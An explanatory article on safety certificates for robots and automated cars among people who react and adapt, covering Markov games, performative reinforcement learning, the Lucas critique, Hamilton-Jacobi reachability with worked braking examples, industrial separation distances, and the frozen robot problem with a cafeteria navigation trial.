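# Safety guarantees in environments where people and other agents react and adapt

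## How people and other agents break a fixed model of the environment

A safety guarantee for a learning agent is a mathematical statement that a robot, a car or an AI system will avoid certain states, such as a collision, either always or with at least a stated probability. Engineers derive it from a model of how the world responds to the agent's actions. A model of road surfaces, motors and wind may well be wrong, but people and other learning agents add another source of error because they change their behavior as they learn about the agent. For example, a pedestrian's next step depends on what the approaching car does and on what the pedestrian has learned about such cars over the past year. A guarantee can therefore fail even if the car hasn't changed and the proof is correct.

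### The model and the certificate

The usual model is the Markov decision process, which describes one decision-maker acting in steps. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines it by its states s, actions a, a reward for each action in each state, a discount factor that weights early rewards against late ones, and a transition model P(s'|s,a), the probability that the next state is s' if the agent takes action a in state s. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which it improves by trial and error in reinforcement learning. Safe reinforcement learning adds costs, and in its most common formulation the goal is to find the most rewarding policy among those whose expected total cost stays under a limit. For a car, one usually wants a stricter constraint, a minimum distance that holds at every instant.

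Some states count as failures, and the safe set contains the states from which the agent can still avoid them. Engineers call this agent the ego agent when other agents are present. A car travelling at 60 km/h ten metres from a wall across the road has not failed yet, but it is outside the safe set because it cannot brake in time. Safety here always depends on assumptions. In *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2024), the assurance holds provided that all the model's actual errors stay within a bound fixed in advance.

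A safety certificate is a proof, or a statistical bound, that the agent will keep out of the failure states. One common kind, the barrier certificate, uses a function B that gives every state a non-negative number. B is at most some small c in the starting states and at least 1 in the failure states, and its expected value at the next step is never higher than its present value. A non-negative quantity that starts at or below c and does not rise on average has a probability of at most c of ever reaching 1, so the agent stays safe with probability at least 1 − c. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) starts from a theorem of this type. According to *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025), the attraction is that it gives a lower bound on the probability of safety without exhaustively computing the exact probability.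 But the expected value is calculated under the transition model P. If P changes, B may rise on average where it used to fall, and the proof no longer guarantees the bound.

### A second agent inside the model

The general model for several decision-makers is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Shapley (1953) introduced in *Stochastic Games*. The state and the players' actions together determine the payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game and credit Shapley with proving that it has a stationary equilibrium. Littman (1994) brought it into machine learning in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that a Markov decision process can represent other agents only as part of the environment, with fixed behavior.

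With two agents the transition model is P(s'|s,a,b), where b is what the other one does. Someone who knows the other agent's policy μ can average b away and return to a model with one agent:

P_μ(s'|s,a) = Σ_b μ(b|s,a) P(s'|s,a,b)

P_μ, the probability that s' follows when the ego agent takes action a in state s, is a sum over the other agent's possible actions b. Each term is the probability μ that the other agent takes b, multiplied by the probability that s' then follows. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) writes the formula for agents that move at the same time, so μ depends only on the state. If μ also depends on a, the formula covers another agent that sees the ego agent's move and responds to it. As long as μ stays the same, P_μ is an ordinary transition model, and every method for certifying a single agent applies to it. But μ describes the other agent's behavior, which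 can change, so P_μ is not a fixed property of the physical environment, even though it is written like one.

An experiment by Littman shows how much a policy's performance can depend on that factor. Two players compete in a simplified game of soccer on a four-by-five grid. One used Q-learning, a standard single-agent method, to learn for a million steps against an opponent that moved at random, and then won 99.4% of its completed games against that opponent. Littman froze this policy and trained a new opponent specifically to beat it. The frozen player won none of about 5,500 completed games against this challenger, although the policy and the rules were unchanged and only μ differed. A Q-learner trained against another Q-learner won 99.5% of its games against the random player and none against its challenger, whereas two players trained to maximise their worst-case reward still won 35%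 and 37.5% of games against theirs. The drop may be less severe in other settings, because soccer is a game of pure conflict, whereas most pedestrians, for example, try to avoid being hit. Littman also attributes much of the drop to Q-learning's deterministic policies, since every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence.

### Reaction, adaptation and drift

Researchers tend to call all such problems "non-stationarity", a label that *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) considers too broad for useful comparisons. For safety, it may be better to classify these problems by which factor in the averaging formula changes and why.

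A driver who brakes whenever another car's nose crosses the lane marking is a reactive agent, because the driver's behaviour depends on the ego agent's action by a fixed rule. The ego agent therefore can't assume that it can forecast everyone else's motion first and then plan a path around the forecast. A larger model can account for the reaction. It keeps the action a in μ(b|s,a), and if the driver responds to the last three seconds rather than just the present, it includes those three seconds in the state. This model is harder to estimate but still fixed.

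An adaptive agent changes the rule it follows as it gains experience of the ego agent, so the P_μ used in the certificate can no longer be assumed to match the P_μ on the street. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, write the transition model as P_π, a function of the deployed policy π. One motivating example is an automated car that changes how pedestrians and other drivers behave, until the environment no longer resembles the one its designers had in mind. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, let the change happen slowly, so that the current environment depends on its own past as well as on the policy. A successful trial in the first weeks can then be weak evidence of later safety. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out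 that when the other agents are machines that also learn, an agent's expected return can change even if its own policy and the objective environment do not. Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, identify this instability, together with constraints that involve several agents at once, as the main difficulty in guaranteeing safety without a central controller. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that most work in reinforcement learning nevertheless ignores the deployed policy's effect on the environment.

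Drift is change that would have happened whatever the agent did. For example, tyres wear, winter comes, or the city resurfaces a road, and the transition probabilities P(s'|s,a,b) change. This breaks the assumption that the system is the same at all times. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) explicitly makes that assumption for its safety filter, a module that checks each action an agent proposes and replaces an unsafe action with a similar safe one. The filter also needs a nominal model and a bounded set of possible errors around it, so it can tolerate drift that stays within that set.

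Adaptation and drift can look exactly alike in a log of past data, and confusing them can lead to bad decisions. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) gives a toy example of a robot that does a daily task by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors and lowers the next day's reward for both gaits. A method that mistakes this decline for drift makes the robot run every day, because running is better on any given day, and ruins it. The standard theory of changing environments helps little here because, as *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) notes, it typically assumes that the shifts are bounded in amount and independent of the policy.

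Formally, adaptation can be treated as reaction over a longer period. If the state includes a pedestrian's whole experience of automated cars, the model is fixed again. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* includes a proposition that any process with changing transitions is equivalent to an unchanging one with a larger, partly hidden state. However, this larger model is hard to estimate. If the change is arbitrary, the hidden state has to include an unlimited history, and, as Chandak and colleagues say of public health, there is only one history, which nobody can reset and run again under another policy. They therefore assume that the way things change is itself fixed. The line between a reactive and an adaptive agent thus depends partly on how much the modeller has managed to put into the state. But a certificate has to use the model available, and data from before deployment contain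 little about how people will behave after a year of deployment.

### A pedestrian crossing, in invented numbers

Suppose that a car can hit someone at a certain crossing only if a pedestrian steps out. When the engineers collect their data, pedestrians step out in 2% of the car's approaches, and 1 in 1,000 of those cases leads to a collision. Averaging over both cases, waiting and stepping out, gives a risk of 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002 per approach. The car passes because this is one-fifth of the certified limit of 0.0001.

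This car always stops for people. Over the following months, people learn this and step out in front of it more often, until 30% do so. The collision risk per approach is now 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0003, three times the limit. The software, the brakes and the chance that a given step-out ends in a collision have not changed since certification. The car exceeded its limit when the step-out rate passed 10%. Counting collisions would have been a slow way to detect this, since even at the new rate only one is expected in about 3,300 approaches, whereas counting step-outs would have shown the change within a few dozen approaches.

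If the rate had gone up because a school opened next to the crossing, the risk would still be 0.0003, but the engineers could measure the new rate, improve the braking and certify the car again at 30%. If the rate went up because people trust the car, better braking may make them trust it more, which would push the rate above 30% soon after the improved car is on the road.

### The Lucas critique

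Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast prompts activity that changes the outcome it predicts, and concluded that such forecasting was impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, partly answered him by showing that if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, and both lie between 0 and 1, at least one forecast will still be correct after it is published. By the same reasoning, if the step-out rate that designers assume shapes their car, and the car in turn shapes the rate, some assumed rate may still be right after deployment, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the car is safe enough at that rate.

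The best-known statement of this problem is the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. Large statistical models at the time computed the economy's next state from its present state, policy, random shocks and a list of parameters θ estimated from past data. Economists compared policies by running each one through the model with the same θ. Lucas objected that θ summarizes the decisions of households and firms, which depend on their expectations, which in turn depend on the policy. The parameters are therefore a function θ(λ) of the policy rule λ, and a comparison that holds them constant is invalid however well the model fits past data.

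His example was the trade-off between inflation and unemployment, which was permanent in the leading models. In Lucas's small model, suppliers produce more when prices are higher than they expected, because they partly mistake a general rise in prices for a rise in the price of their own goods. While average inflation stays constant, there is a stable link between inflation and output in the data. Once a government permanently raises average inflation and suppliers come to expect it, the higher prices no longer surprise them and the extra output disappears.

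Lucas granted that the models predicted the next few quarters well, but denied that this was evidence about what would happen under an untried policy. Similarly, a pedestrian predictor's excellent record on streets without the new car is not evidence about how pedestrians will behave once the car is there. Lucas also distinguished drift from adaptation, noting in a footnote that some parameters change merely because technology does. In a less quoted part of the critique, he argued that when a policy is an announced rule that everyone understands, there is some hope of estimating the response to it from past data. His argument relies on people deciding optimally, and pedestrians may be too inattentive or too set in their ways to change much. The critique is a reason not to treat μ as constant without evidence, but how far and how fast μ moves has to be observed.

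### What may one assume about others?

A certificate for a car among people needs something to replace μ, and researchers disagree about what that can be. One approach is to assume the worst. The other agent may take any action within a control bound, the set of actions that the analysis allows it, and the certificate must hold even for the most harmful choice. Safety then becomes a game against an adversary, and the value of the game satisfies the Isaacs equation. Under this assumption, everyone at the invented crossing steps out at the worst moment, and the risk is at least ten times the limit. Designers of interaction-aware planners prefer to model how pedestrians and drivers respond to the car's movements, and to plan using the predicted response. A third approach is to assume that others follow rules, such as a duty not to step out inside the car's stopping distance, and to certify only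 that the car will not cause a collision while they do. A fourth is to begin cautiously and update a belief about the particular pedestrian as they show what they are doing, which narrows the range of behaviour the car must guard against. The last approach is to treat the 2% as true only of the present car, and to recalibrate the bound with new data after every change of policy.

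## Assuming the worst: safety as a game against an adversary

An engineer who does not know μ, the rule a pedestrian acts by, can leave it out of the certificate. A worst-case analysis drops the probabilities from the averaging formula, keeps only the control bound, and checks whether the car can avoid failure whichever allowed action the pedestrian takes next. If it can, the car is safe under every μ that stays within the bound, including one that changes after a year of deployment. At the invented crossing, the proof would still hold if the share of people who step out rose from 2% to 100%.

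A safety proof can treat pedestrians as adversaries without assuming that they want to be hit. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, explain that the adversary may even stand for something like wind, which does not react to the controller, because one of the possible disturbances will still be the worst. The same proof covers a child chasing a ball and another company's learning robot, since both have physical limits on how they can move. Lucas's critique has little force here, because a person's top running speed does not depend on the car's policy. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2019), in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, also give a practical argument against relying on prediction alone. A model of human driving may miss rare but dangerous actions, and planners that use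 such models are usually too slow to respond when a driver does something the model did not predict.

The assumption is also less pessimistic than it sounds, because the car can react too. Over five seconds, someone walking at 2 m/s could reach any point within 10 m, and a car that had to stay out of that whole disc (the person's forward reachable set) could hardly drive down a street. In a game, the car only has to ensure at each moment that it can still avoid a collision, whatever the person does next.

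### From pursuit games to reachable tubes

The mathematics comes from the study of pursuit. In *Differential Games* (1965), Rufus Isaacs analysed contests in which two players steer continuously, and worked out the regions from which a pursuer can capture an evader. A contest with a yes-or-no outcome, such as capture, is a "game of kind". A "game of degree", in which the players compete over a number, is easier to solve. Bansal and colleagues explain that one can turn a game of kind into a game of degree by letting the players compete over the distance to failure, then reading off the yes-or-no outcome from the sign of the result.

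Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, gave this idea the form that most engineers now use. They wanted the backward reachable tube, which contains every state from which the opponent can force a failure at some time within a given horizon, whatever the ego agent does. The safe set is everything outside the tube. One difficulty was that a standard game of this type scores only the final moment, so an evader could "win" by driving into a collision and out the other side before time ran out. Mitchell and colleagues therefore gave the pursuer the power to freeze the motion at any instant, and proved that the score of this modified game identifies exactly the tube of the original one. The value V of the game then solves a version of the Isaacs equation:

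∂V/∂t + min{0, max_a min_b ∇V · f(x,a,b)} = 0, with V(x,0) = g(x)

Here x is the joint state of both players, f is the rate at which it changes, a and b are the controls of the ego agent and the opponent, and g is the margin to failure, which is zero or less in the failure states. The gradient ∇V points in the direction that improves safety fastest, so the max-min term is the rate at which V would change if both played their best. The zero comes from the power to freeze the state. As one solves backwards from the final time, t = 0, V can only fall or stay the same, and the tube is the set of states where it has reached zero or less.

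Mitchell and colleagues tested the method on a game between two identical cars that drive at constant speed and control only how fast they turn. The joint state has three dimensions, two for relative position and one for relative heading. The computed boundary differed from the known exact solution by less than 3% of a grid cell on average. They then applied the method to about 1,600 cases from the air traffic centre in Oakland, treating each aircraft in turn as the pursuer and any separation under five nautical miles as a failure. It caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. The method suits high-altitude traffic because aircraft normally fly so far apart that guarding against a hostile turn restricts them little, whereas cars in neighbouring lanes are much closer together.

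### The recursion, worked through

In discrete time, the safety value satisfies a short recursion:

V(x) = min{g(x), max_u min_d V(f(x,u,d))}

The ego agent chooses u, the other agent chooses d from the control bound, and f now gives the next joint state. V(x) is the smallest margin that will ever occur from x onwards if both play their best. To compute it, one sets V equal to g everywhere and applies the right-hand side again and again. Each pass looks one step further ahead, and the calculation is finished when the values stop changing. The safe set consists of the states where V is at least zero. (Whether zero itself counts as safe is a matter of convention. The lemma in Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, covers only the clear cases: with a positive value the controller has an answer to every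 strategy of the opponent, and with a negative value the opponent has a strategy that defeats every answer.)

The order of max and min determines which player sees the other's choice before acting. Here the maximum is outside, so the car commits to u first and the other agent picks d after seeing it. If a car can swerve left or right and a cyclist can block either side, the cyclist wins this game, although the car would win if it moved second. In continuous time, the other agent instead uses a "non-anticipative" strategy, which can respond to the car's present action but not to its future ones. Mitchell and colleagues chose this arrangement because any error in modelling what each player knows should make the unsafe set larger rather than smaller.

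Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s can brake at 5 m/s², and a person in its path can approach at up to 2 m/s. The margin is the gap between them in metres, each step lasts one second, and the game ends when the car stops, so the value for a stopped car is the gap. At 5 m/s, the car's best action is to brake. It covers 2.5 m in its last second while the person covers 2 m, so the value is the gap minus 4.5. At 10 m/s, braking to 5 m/s takes another second, in which the car covers 7.5 m and the person 2 m. The value is then the gap minus 14, so the boundary of the safe set at 10 m/s is a gap of 14 m.

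The same figure of 14 m follows from the stopping distance: the car needs 10 m and 2 s to stop, and the person walks 4 m in that time. Someone who can run at 8 m/s covers 16 m in the same time, so the car needs 26 m. Both figures assume that the car starts braking immediately. A delay of half a second adds 6 m for the walker and 9 m for the runner.

Ending the game when the car stops ignores that a person who keeps walking can still touch the stopped car. If any contact counts as failure and the car cannot back away, no gap is large enough. A walker 100 m from a parked car reaches it in 50 seconds. Over an unlimited horizon, the safe set is therefore empty, and no way of driving can guarantee that the car avoids contact. The engineer can limit the horizon or redefine failure, for instance as contact while the car is still moving, as the rule-based guarantees discussed later do. Two cars are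 an easier case. Leung and colleagues gave both the same limits on power, steering and friction, so a hostile car starting far enough away could never catch the other. They note that with unequal engines the tube may grow without limit, and the guarantee then holds only for the horizon computed.

### Separation distances around industrial robots

Factories use the same reasoning when people work near robot arms without a fence. One permitted method is speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors track the distance to the nearest person and the robot slows or stops before that distance becomes too small. The specification ISO/TS 15066 set out the method in 2016, and the consultancy IBF Solutions says the specification's content is now part of ISO 10218-2. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, has a clause on the method and a mandatory annex on the separation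 distance.

The distance has to cover how far a worker can approach while the robot reacts and stops, how far the robot moves in that time, and any measurement error. Suppose an arm takes 0.1 s to react and 0.4 s to stop, and moves 0.3 m towards the worker in that time. A worker approaching at 2 m/s covers 1 m, so with 0.1 m for sensor error, the robot must begin stopping when the worker is 1.4 m away. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the worker is careful or has grown used to the robot.

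A robot arm in a factory is easier to make safe than a car on a street because it is usually bolted down and can stop almost at once, and because the employer decides who comes near it. The employer can tighten the control bound itself, for example by keeping children and vehicles out of the area, whereas a car's designer has to accept whoever is on the road. ISO 10218-2 does not cover hazards that arise when the public has access.

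### Putting the game under a planner

Once V is known, a safety filter, the module that replaces a planner's unsafe actions, can use it to decide when to intervene. In the simplest version, the filter leaves the planner's actions unchanged while V is positive and applies the action with the highest safety value when V reaches zero. The car in the example would hold 10 m/s until the walker was 14 m away and then brake fully. In practice, the filter has to act slightly early to keep the next state safe too. At 100 checks per second, this adds only 12 cm to the 14 m.

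Leung and colleagues built a gentler filter and put it under an interactive planner on a full-size test car. In their traffic-weaving task, two cars start side by side and must swap lanes within a short distance, as they might where traffic joins and leaves a motorway. The planner predicted the human driver's behaviour and updated its trajectory about three times a second, and a controller turned the trajectory into steering and force commands 100 times a second. Whenever V dropped to 0.05 or below, the controller looked for commands that would keep V from falling further even if the human driver did the worst possible thing, and chose among them mainly by how well they followed the plan. For safety, the human drove either a virtual car with a joystick or a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car.

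The test car avoided collisions even when the other car drove carelessly into its path. Its safety scores almost equalled those of a filter that switched to the best avoidance manoeuvre, with less hard braking and sharp swerving. In a simulation, it also avoided a car that curved into its lane, whereas a baseline that assumed the other car would hold its speed and heading crashed into it.

In every case, however, V briefly fell below zero, which should be impossible if the theory applies. Leung and colleagues attribute this mainly to the steering, because their calculation assumed the front wheels could change angle instantly, while the real ones take about two seconds to turn from one extreme to the other. In one run V dropped from about 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second, which can be read as the cars overlapping by 30 cm if both had played perfectly from then on. The trials are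 good evidence that the filter helps against careless driving, but they do not confirm the guarantee. The human driver was also probably a much weaker opponent than the one in the equations.

A larger safety buffer would not have solved this problem. Two cars travelling normally side by side at 8 m/s have a value of only about 0.5, so a buffer big enough to allow for the slow steering would have ruled out the lane swap. Even with the small buffer, a human-driven car that merely kept to its lane, slightly off centre, could make the test car swerve. Cars driving normally in adjacent lanes are always close to a possible sideswipe, and a worst-case filter does not account for how rare sideswipes are.

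### The cost of dimensions

The standard method stores V at every point of a grid over the joint state, so the memory and computation it needs grow exponentially with the number of state variables. If positions are measured relative to the car, each pedestrian adds two variables, and the car's speed adds one. With 50 grid points per variable, one pedestrian requires 125,000 grid points, two require about 312 million and three about 780 billion. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could handle up to three variables interactively, and four or five slowly. Leung and colleagues handled seven in about 70 hours on an eight-core processor, but with only 9 or 13 grid points per variable. Their grid points were 2.5 m apart along the direction of travel, and Leung and colleagues suggest that this coarse spacing may also have contributed to the negative values.

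Even a calculation on a fine grid does not quite prove that a system is safe. The algorithm of Mitchell and colleagues is designed to be as accurate as possible rather than cautious. It can err in either direction, so it may label some unsafe states near the boundary as safe. Bansal and colleagues describe ways to split certain systems into smaller ones, which gave exact results for six- and ten-dimensional models of a quadrotor drone. When an exact split is impossible, treating some of the state variables as additional disturbances gives a cautious result but makes the computed unsafe set larger.

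Another option is to replace the grid with a neural network. DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin published in 2021, trains a network to approximately satisfy the Isaacs equation. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, describe such a network as fast to query but harder to certify. Even if the average training error is small, the error may be large in a state the robot later visits. ISAACS, a 2023 method by Kai-Chieh Hsu, Duy Nguyen and Jaime Fisac, trains a controller against an adversary that also learns. If the adversary fails to learn the most damaging attack, the computed value is too high, and the controller appears safer than it is.

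*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest of these examples, a driving assistant for a racing simulator. Its network takes in 133 numbers describing the car, the track and the nearest opponent, and was trained for more than three weeks on 12.8 million simulated steps. The resulting filter makes the smallest change to the driver's input that keeps the next safety value above a set fraction of the present one. It therefore intervenes earlier and more lightly than a last-resort filter, which acts only at the safety boundary. In a study with 83 participants, it was active for 30.3% of the driving time, against 19.7% for the last-resort filter, but its average correction was smaller (0.184 against 0.305 on the paper's scale).

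Oh and colleagues say that any theoretical guarantee depends on the learned function being valid, which they did not try to establish. They also left out the minimum over d and treated the opponent as part of the environment, because a truly adversarial opponent could sideswipe the car at any time and would make overtaking impossible. The value function therefore depends on how the simulator's own cars drive, which brings back the fixed μ that the worst-case method was meant to remove. The results are consistent with this reading but hardly prove it. Compared with unassisted driving, the filter significantly reduced the rates of failure overall and of leaving the track, but the reduction in collisions was not statistically significant. Oh and colleagues say the lack of an adversary is one likely reason.

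### Solving the game on board

Until recently, engineers computed V once, in advance, and the robot looked it up while driving. Such a table is only as good as the physics assumed when it was made. Weekly and Bayen, the second of whom co-wrote the 2005 paper, published a solver in 2026 that recomputes the whole tube on a graphics processor while the robot moves. They ran it on a workstation card and on an embedded computer of the kind a robot could carry:

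| Problem | Grid cells | Workstation, updates per second | Embedded computer, updates per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, vehicle drifting in wind | 40,000 | 74–147 | 27–54 |
| 3D, pursuit | about 133,000 | 112 | 35 |
| 4D, pursuit, coarse grid | about 924,000 | 61 | 19 |
| 4D, pursuit, finer grid | about 6.8 million | 4.5 | not reported |

At these speeds, a car could update its safe set when the road turns icy or a faster kind of road user appears. But it could not handle many more variables. Weekly and Bayen put the practical limit at four dimensions and say of the exponential growth that "we only move the constants". They have not yet tested the solver as a safety filter. Their closed-loop demonstration was a simulated fleet of six quadcopters sent to fires in shifting wind, and they say the most direct next test is a comparison with precomputed and neural filters.

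### The choice of bound, and more than one opponent

A worst-case certificate replaces a theory of behaviour with a control bound, and someone has to choose that bound. Suppose engineers certify the car for people approaching at 2 m/s, so that it brakes at 14 m, but a person runs at it at 8 m/s. The car is still travelling at 5.6 m/s when it hits them about 0.9 s later. A bound of 8 m/s would cover the runner, but the car would then have to start braking at 26 m for everyone in its path, including people standing still. Engineers can try to avoid this choice by tightening the bound as evidence about the particular person comes in, but they may tighten it wrongly. The bound can also go out of date. If electric scooters become common on pavements, a limit based on walking speed is too low, even though no individual has changed how they respond to cars.

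Mistakes about physics can matter just as much. If a wet road limits braking to 2.5 m/s², the car takes 20 m and 4 s to stop, and the safe distance from a walker doubles to 28 m. A car that still used the dry-road distance could hit someone who never exceeded the bound.

The hardest limitation to overcome is probably the number of opponents. Most of these calculations involve one, and separate guarantees against two opponents do not guarantee safety against both at once, since avoiding one may put the car in the path of the other. Leung and colleagues had a mild form of this problem with a wall at the road's edge. To save dimensions, they computed the car's game against the human driver separately from its safety from the wall, so both constraints could apply at once with no proof that a single command would satisfy them. Bansal and colleagues report a method that coordinates pairwise solutions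 to guarantee safety for three vehicles, which had been intractable, and a simulation with eight. But such a scheme has all its vehicles follow a protocol, which pedestrians do not. In a crowd where everyone may make the worst possible move, a car may have no safe way forward. Leung and colleagues concede that absolute safety on a crowded road may not be realistic. They suggest treating V as a quantity to optimize instead of a limit, and redefining it to reflect the severity of a crash, so that when a collision cannot be ruled out, the car's controls would at least favor a slow or glancing one.

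## The frozen robot problem and the case for counting on cooperation

*Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described the freezing robot problem, also called the frozen robot problem, which affects robots moving through crowds. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner rates every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. These manoeuvres can also be dangerous, as in a later cafeteria trial where a robot making way for people ran into a wall. Trautman and Krause argued that people get through crowds by making room for one another, and that a planner that doesn't account for this will freeze in a dense enough crowd even if it predicts every person's movements perfectly.

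### Why better forecasts do not cure freezing

Roboticists had mostly blamed the frozen robot problem on uncertainty about each person's future position, which grows with every step the planner looks ahead. Some researchers therefore built more accurate models of how individuals walk. Others held the uncertainty at a small fixed value, reasoning that the robot would replan before errors in its predictions mattered.

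Suppose two people walk towards a robot side by side, with a 1.6 m gap between them. The robot is 0.6 m wide, and the uncertainty about each person's position grows by 0.5 m per second. After t seconds, the space that is certain to be free is 1.6 − 2 × 0.5t metres. This shrinks to the robot's width after one second, so the planner cannot use the gap in any plan that takes longer. If each person moves aside by 0.3 m, the gap widens to 2.2 m and stays usable for 1.6 seconds. At a closing speed of 1.5 m/s, the robot can then plan to go between them from 2.4 m away instead of 1.5 m.

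Better forecasts would also help here, since without uncertainty the robot fits through the original gap with half a metre to spare on each side. But if the two people walk only 0.5 m apart, the gap is too narrow however accurate the forecast, and the robot has to go round. If each person moves aside by 0.3 m, the gap becomes 1.1 m and the robot fits. Similarly, in a dense crowd the robot has no free space until people make room for it. Accuracy still matters, because with the original uncertainty even the 1.1 m gap is usable for only half a second.

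Trautman (2013), in his thesis *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, puts the argument in general form. A planner looks for the robot path f_R with the lowest expected cost:

J(f_R) = ∫ c(f_R, f_1, …, f_n) p(f_1, …, f_n | z) df_1 … df_n

Here f_1 to f_n are the paths of n people, z is everything the robot has observed, and the cost c is the length of the robot's path plus penalties for collisions. With perfect forecasts, p is concentrated on a single set of paths, and J is the cost of taking path f_R among them. Each extra person adds a path that the robot must avoid and cannot change, so on a floor of fixed size the cost of the best route keeps rising as the crowd grows. Uncertainty doesn't lower this cost, because a planner that knows the paths does at least as well on average as one that doesn't. A worst-case method such as Hamilton-Jacobi reachability must allow for those same paths and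 many others, so it will freeze at least as readily.

The proof does not give the density at which freezing begins. Its "perfect" forecast covers only what each person will do regardless of the robot. A forecast of how people would respond to each possible robot path would include the gaps they open for it. In the notation used earlier, the planner uses μ(b|s) where it should use μ(b|s,a). The proof is therefore an objection to treating people's motion as independent of the robot's, but it does not show that people will make room.

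### Interacting Gaussian processes

Trautman and Krause's remedy was to put the robot into the forecast as one more member of the crowd. Their model starts with a separate Gaussian process for the robot and for each person. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole paths, defined by an average path and a rule for how strongly positions at different times are linked. Trautman learned this rule from recorded tracks, and treated a person's destination as an observation of where the path ends. The model then multiplies the separate distributions by an interaction potential ψ:

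p(f_R, f_1, …, f_n | z) = (1/Z) ψ(f_R, f_1, …, f_n) p(f_R | z) p(f_1 | z) … p(f_n | z)

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The potential is itself a product, with one factor for every pair of agents at every future time step:

1 − α exp(−d²/2h²)

In this factor, d is the distance between the two agents at that moment, h sets the safety margin, and α sets the strength of the repulsion. Trautman used values of α between 0.9 and 0.99. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if the two paths meet, 0.4 at a distance of h, and 0.99 at a distance of 3h. Two paths that stay h apart for ten steps keep about a ten-thousandth of their original weight. Sets of paths in which the robot and the people steer around each other lose very little weight, so they become the most probable.

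The program approximates the most probable set of paths by drawing random paths for everyone and weighting each combination by ψ. The robot takes the first step of its own path in that set, then observes the crowd again and recomputes, about ten times a second.

Trautman rejected a simpler design that predicts how people will respond to whatever path the robot picks, because it assumes the robot can control the crowd. Such a robot would be obnoxious and possibly dangerous. In the joint model, the robot gives way as well. But the model does not provide a safety certificate. If a person will most probably step aside, the robot may proceed as though they will, even when the model gives a 30% chance that they won't.

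### The cafeteria trial

Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the idea among lunchtime crowds in a Caltech cafeteria (*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, 2013). A wheeled robot had to travel 6 m between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain, at no more than 0.3 m/s. Over about three months, the team attempted around 800 runs and completed 488. Overhead cameras tracked the diners, and the planner received the positions of the five people most likely to collide with the robot.

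The team tested two versions of the interacting model, one with a single known destination for each person and a fuller one with several possible destinations. For comparison, a non-cooperative planner used the same individual forecasts as the fuller version but did not account for people responding to the robot. A reactive planner, based on the widely used dynamic window approach, drove straight ahead at the highest speed it calculated to be safe. Six people also steered the robot by remote control. During the autonomous runs, an operator stopped the robot if it came within 1 m of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, and the team counted these runs as unsafe.

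The non-cooperative planner was unsafe in 63% of its 126 runs, compared with 28% of 89 runs for the simpler interacting model and 19% of 108 for the fuller one. The more than threefold difference between the first and last rates overstates the fuller model's benefit, because the non-cooperative planner happened to face denser crowds. Judging by their results at each density, the interacting models would have been unsafe in about 42% and 32% of runs if they had faced the same mix of crowds. The fuller model's rate would then be about half the non-cooperative planner's. Trautman and colleagues explain that the non-cooperative planner tended to creep along the walls to avoid people, and that the robot could not steer precisely enough to do this safely.

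The reactive planner was always safe, but it stopped moving forward in crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre. In crowds of up to nearly 1 person per square metre, the fuller interacting model took about as long as the human operators at most densities. But all five of its runs above 0.8 people per square metre, where people stand nearly shoulder to shoulder, were unsafe.

Several features of the trial may have made people more accommodating than usual. Signs at the doors warned diners about the robot, and the operator followed it within a few metres. The operator was always Trautman himself, so the count of unsafe runs depends partly on the judgement of the model's inventor. Diners also had to see the robot before they could make room for it. They hardly noticed its first body, a camera on an arm above a laptop, once the density passed 0.3 people per square metre. The team then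 gave it a frame the size of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

### When people do not make room

Defenders of worst-case analysis can reply that cooperation is also an assumption about μ, and that one person who does not yield is enough to break it. Trautman anticipated this objection. As an unyielding person gets closer, the evidence outweighs the model's initial prediction that they will yield, and the robot goes round them. Whether this happens in time depends largely on speed. The cafeteria robot took half a second to stop and covered at most 15 cm in that time. The car in the earlier example has to determine whether a walker will yield while they are still 14 m apart. Some people also obstruct a robot on purpose. One diner noticed the robot turning on the spot to look for a clear path, and kept moving with it to stay in the way.

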